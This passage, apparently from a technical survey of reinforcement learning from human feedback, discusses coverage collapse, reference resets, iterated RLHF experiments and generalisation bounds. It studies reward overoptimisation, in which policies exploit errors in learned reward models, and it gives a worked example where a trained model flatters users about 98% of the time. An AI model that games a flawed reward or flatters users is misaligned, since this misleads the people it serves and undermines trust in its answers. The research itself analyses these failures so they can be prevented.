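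Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They construct a problem in which the reference policy produces the best response with probability at least 1/6, yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0025 doubles the exponent. The result holds with exact gradients. It also holds with a KL penalty of any weight, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop the best response from first becoming exponentially rare.

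To fix this, they apply a strong penalty but repeatedly replace the reference policy with the latest policy. Each stage is then easy to optimise, and many small improvements add up. For policies with fixed features, they prove that the number of samples and steps needed by versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets depends on how often the original model produced the best response. That number is still very large for the one-in-a-million response.

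Huang and colleagues take the reward as given. Resets look less attractive when the reward is learned, because they can weaken the penalty meant to limit the damage from errors in it. If training solved each stage exactly, $k$ stages with weight $\beta$ would give the ideal tilted policy with weight $\beta/k$, so ten stages would cut the penalty's weight by nine tenths.

### Hidden flaws and forgone gains

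Incomplete optimisation can make a flawed reward look safe. In the background section's example, the reward model scored a peculiar one-in-a-thousand kind of response 5 points above the rest, although it was worse, and the exact optimum at $\beta=0.5$ produced it 96% of the time. If we treat the peculiar kind as a single response and use the same learning rate and exact gradients as before, it makes up only 0.11% of the output after 200 updates, but most of the output within about 2,500. A team that stopped at 200 would see good outputs and might credit the reward model. If the team later used the same reward model for best-of-1,000 sampling, it would select the peculiar kind 63% of the time.

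In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind. If a learned reward is wrong only on responses that are improbable under the initial policy, then policies trained on the learned and true rewards stay close for a limited time. The theorem requires the initial probability of these responses to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it gives no useful guarantee for long runs.

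Stopping early can also do more harm than reaching the ideal policy. Suppose the flattering endorsement has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 0.9. The reward model still correctly ranks the correction above the endorsement, and the exact optimum never flatters. But a model that stops after 3,000 updates flatters about 98% of the time, up from 60% before training. The harm done by training can therefore be greater or less than the ideal policy would suggest, even when the reward and the initial policy are known exactly.

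Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. Scoring a mediocre response too low can keep a policy from settling on it. In the example, scoring the endorsement 0 would make the correction more likely from the first update. They built versions of ranking accuracy that count a mistake according to its effect on training. These usually predicted a model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. Their theory assumes one prompt, fixed features and exact gradients.

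### When the comparisons come from the trained policy

Developers can look for such errors by collecting new comparisons between the trained policy's responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which developers sample two responses from the current policy, ask which is better, add the answer to the dataset, and refit the reward and the policy.

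In the loop, the distribution of response pairs behind the population loss depends on the previous round's policy, so the population can change from round to round. If the reward class contains the true reward, the same reward minimises every round's loss, but if it doesn't, the minimiser can change too, because the fit gives more weight to pairs that have become common. A limit theorem for a fixed distribution doesn't describe where such a process ends up.

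Iteration corrects errors mainly after the policy has begun to exploit them, because what the new comparisons reveal depends on how far optimisation went. When peculiar responses make up 96% of the output, about 77 of every 1,000 new pairs compare a peculiar response with an ordinary one, and people will mostly reject the peculiar one. When training stopped after 200 updates, only about 2 in 1,000 new pairs make that comparison, hardly more than in the original data.

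Some algorithms therefore explore on purpose. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) fits the comparisons but favours rewards under which a very good policy exists. This is the opposite of the pessimism that suits a fixed dataset. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, for linear models, VPO's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The average shortfall per round falls roughly tenfold when $T$ rises a hundredfold. But VPO's policy step is an exact minimisation, so the guarantee does not cover the difficulties of gradient training.

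In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the RLHF loop with real training. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced the annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran almost every design with eight random seeds.

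The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but for most designs the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive for every way of combining the data.

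Pooling also quadruples the dataset by the fourth round, so its advantage could come simply from having more data. Training each proxy only on the latest 1,000 instructions is a better test, and this design also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. That suggests it matters which policy generated the compared responses. However, the first proxy may have been unusually poor because it was trained on so little data, and a better one would have left less room for improvement.

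The starting policy also mattered. Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Continuing from the latest policy is close to the reference resets of Huang and colleagues, which provably help when the reward is correct, but it did badly here with a learned reward.

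### Guarantees for data and optimiser together

The bound of Wills and colleagues for DPO includes optimisation error as a term, but doesn't say how much training would make it small. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, published in January, bound the shortfall of a policy after a given number of gradient steps. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\theta^*\!\cdot\phi$, and that the policy is the reference policy tilted by such a sum, so the class contains the ideal tilted policy. Their bounds on the shortfall in the true penalised objective, with $n$ training prompts and $T$ steps and up to logarithms, are:

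| Policy | Order of the bound | Steps needed to match $n^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum on the training prompts | $n^{-1/2}$ | – |
| Gradient ascent | $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ | $n^2$ |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ | $n^4$ |

For 1,000 prompts, the upper bound is a million steps for gradient ascent and a trillion for the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time. Real training may need far fewer.

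The bounds also require feature coverage. As the number of prompts grows, the directions in which features vary across the responses to the training prompts must come to include nearly all of every possible feature vector, and the part left over must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. To see why this matters, scale the reward so that $\beta=1$. The gradient on the training prompts is then exactly

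$$\nabla J_S(\theta)=V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over the prompts. The gradient is zero only when the remaining error lies in directions where the training responses don't vary, and feature coverage ensures that such errors hardly affect other prompts.

Even with perfect coverage, the constants in the bound for gradient ascent can still allow very slow training. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for one response to each prompt and 0 for all others, and the starting policy gives that response with probability one in a million. Coverage holds perfectly, but the feature's initial variance is only about one in a million. The bound contains a factor that grows with the inverse square root of this variance, and this factor is about 1,000 while the policy stays near its starting point. Ignoring the other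 constants, the bound is $1{,}000\,T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps, which takes $10^{16}$ steps to fall to 0.1.

Li and colleagues' theorem also assumes that training has access to the true reward, so $n$ counts prompts rather than human comparisons, and there is no reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. Even the stochastic version averages exactly over all possible responses to the sampled prompt. Their experiments, which match the predicted rates, are simulations with 24 or 32 dimensions. The result shows that a policy trained on a limited set of prompts can generalise to new ones, but it does not address whether a policy can learn from a limited number of human judgements.

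*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to covering both. It proves that a policy-training method using human feedback converges to within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The number of sampled trajectories required is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64. An earlier method needed the same order when given the rewards directly. The proof relies on gradient dominance, an inequality under which a policy far from the optimum must have a large gradient. Huang and colleagues point out that, for REINFORCE, the constant in this kind of inequality worsens as the policy's coverage of the best response deteriorates, and in their construction it becomes exponentially large during training.
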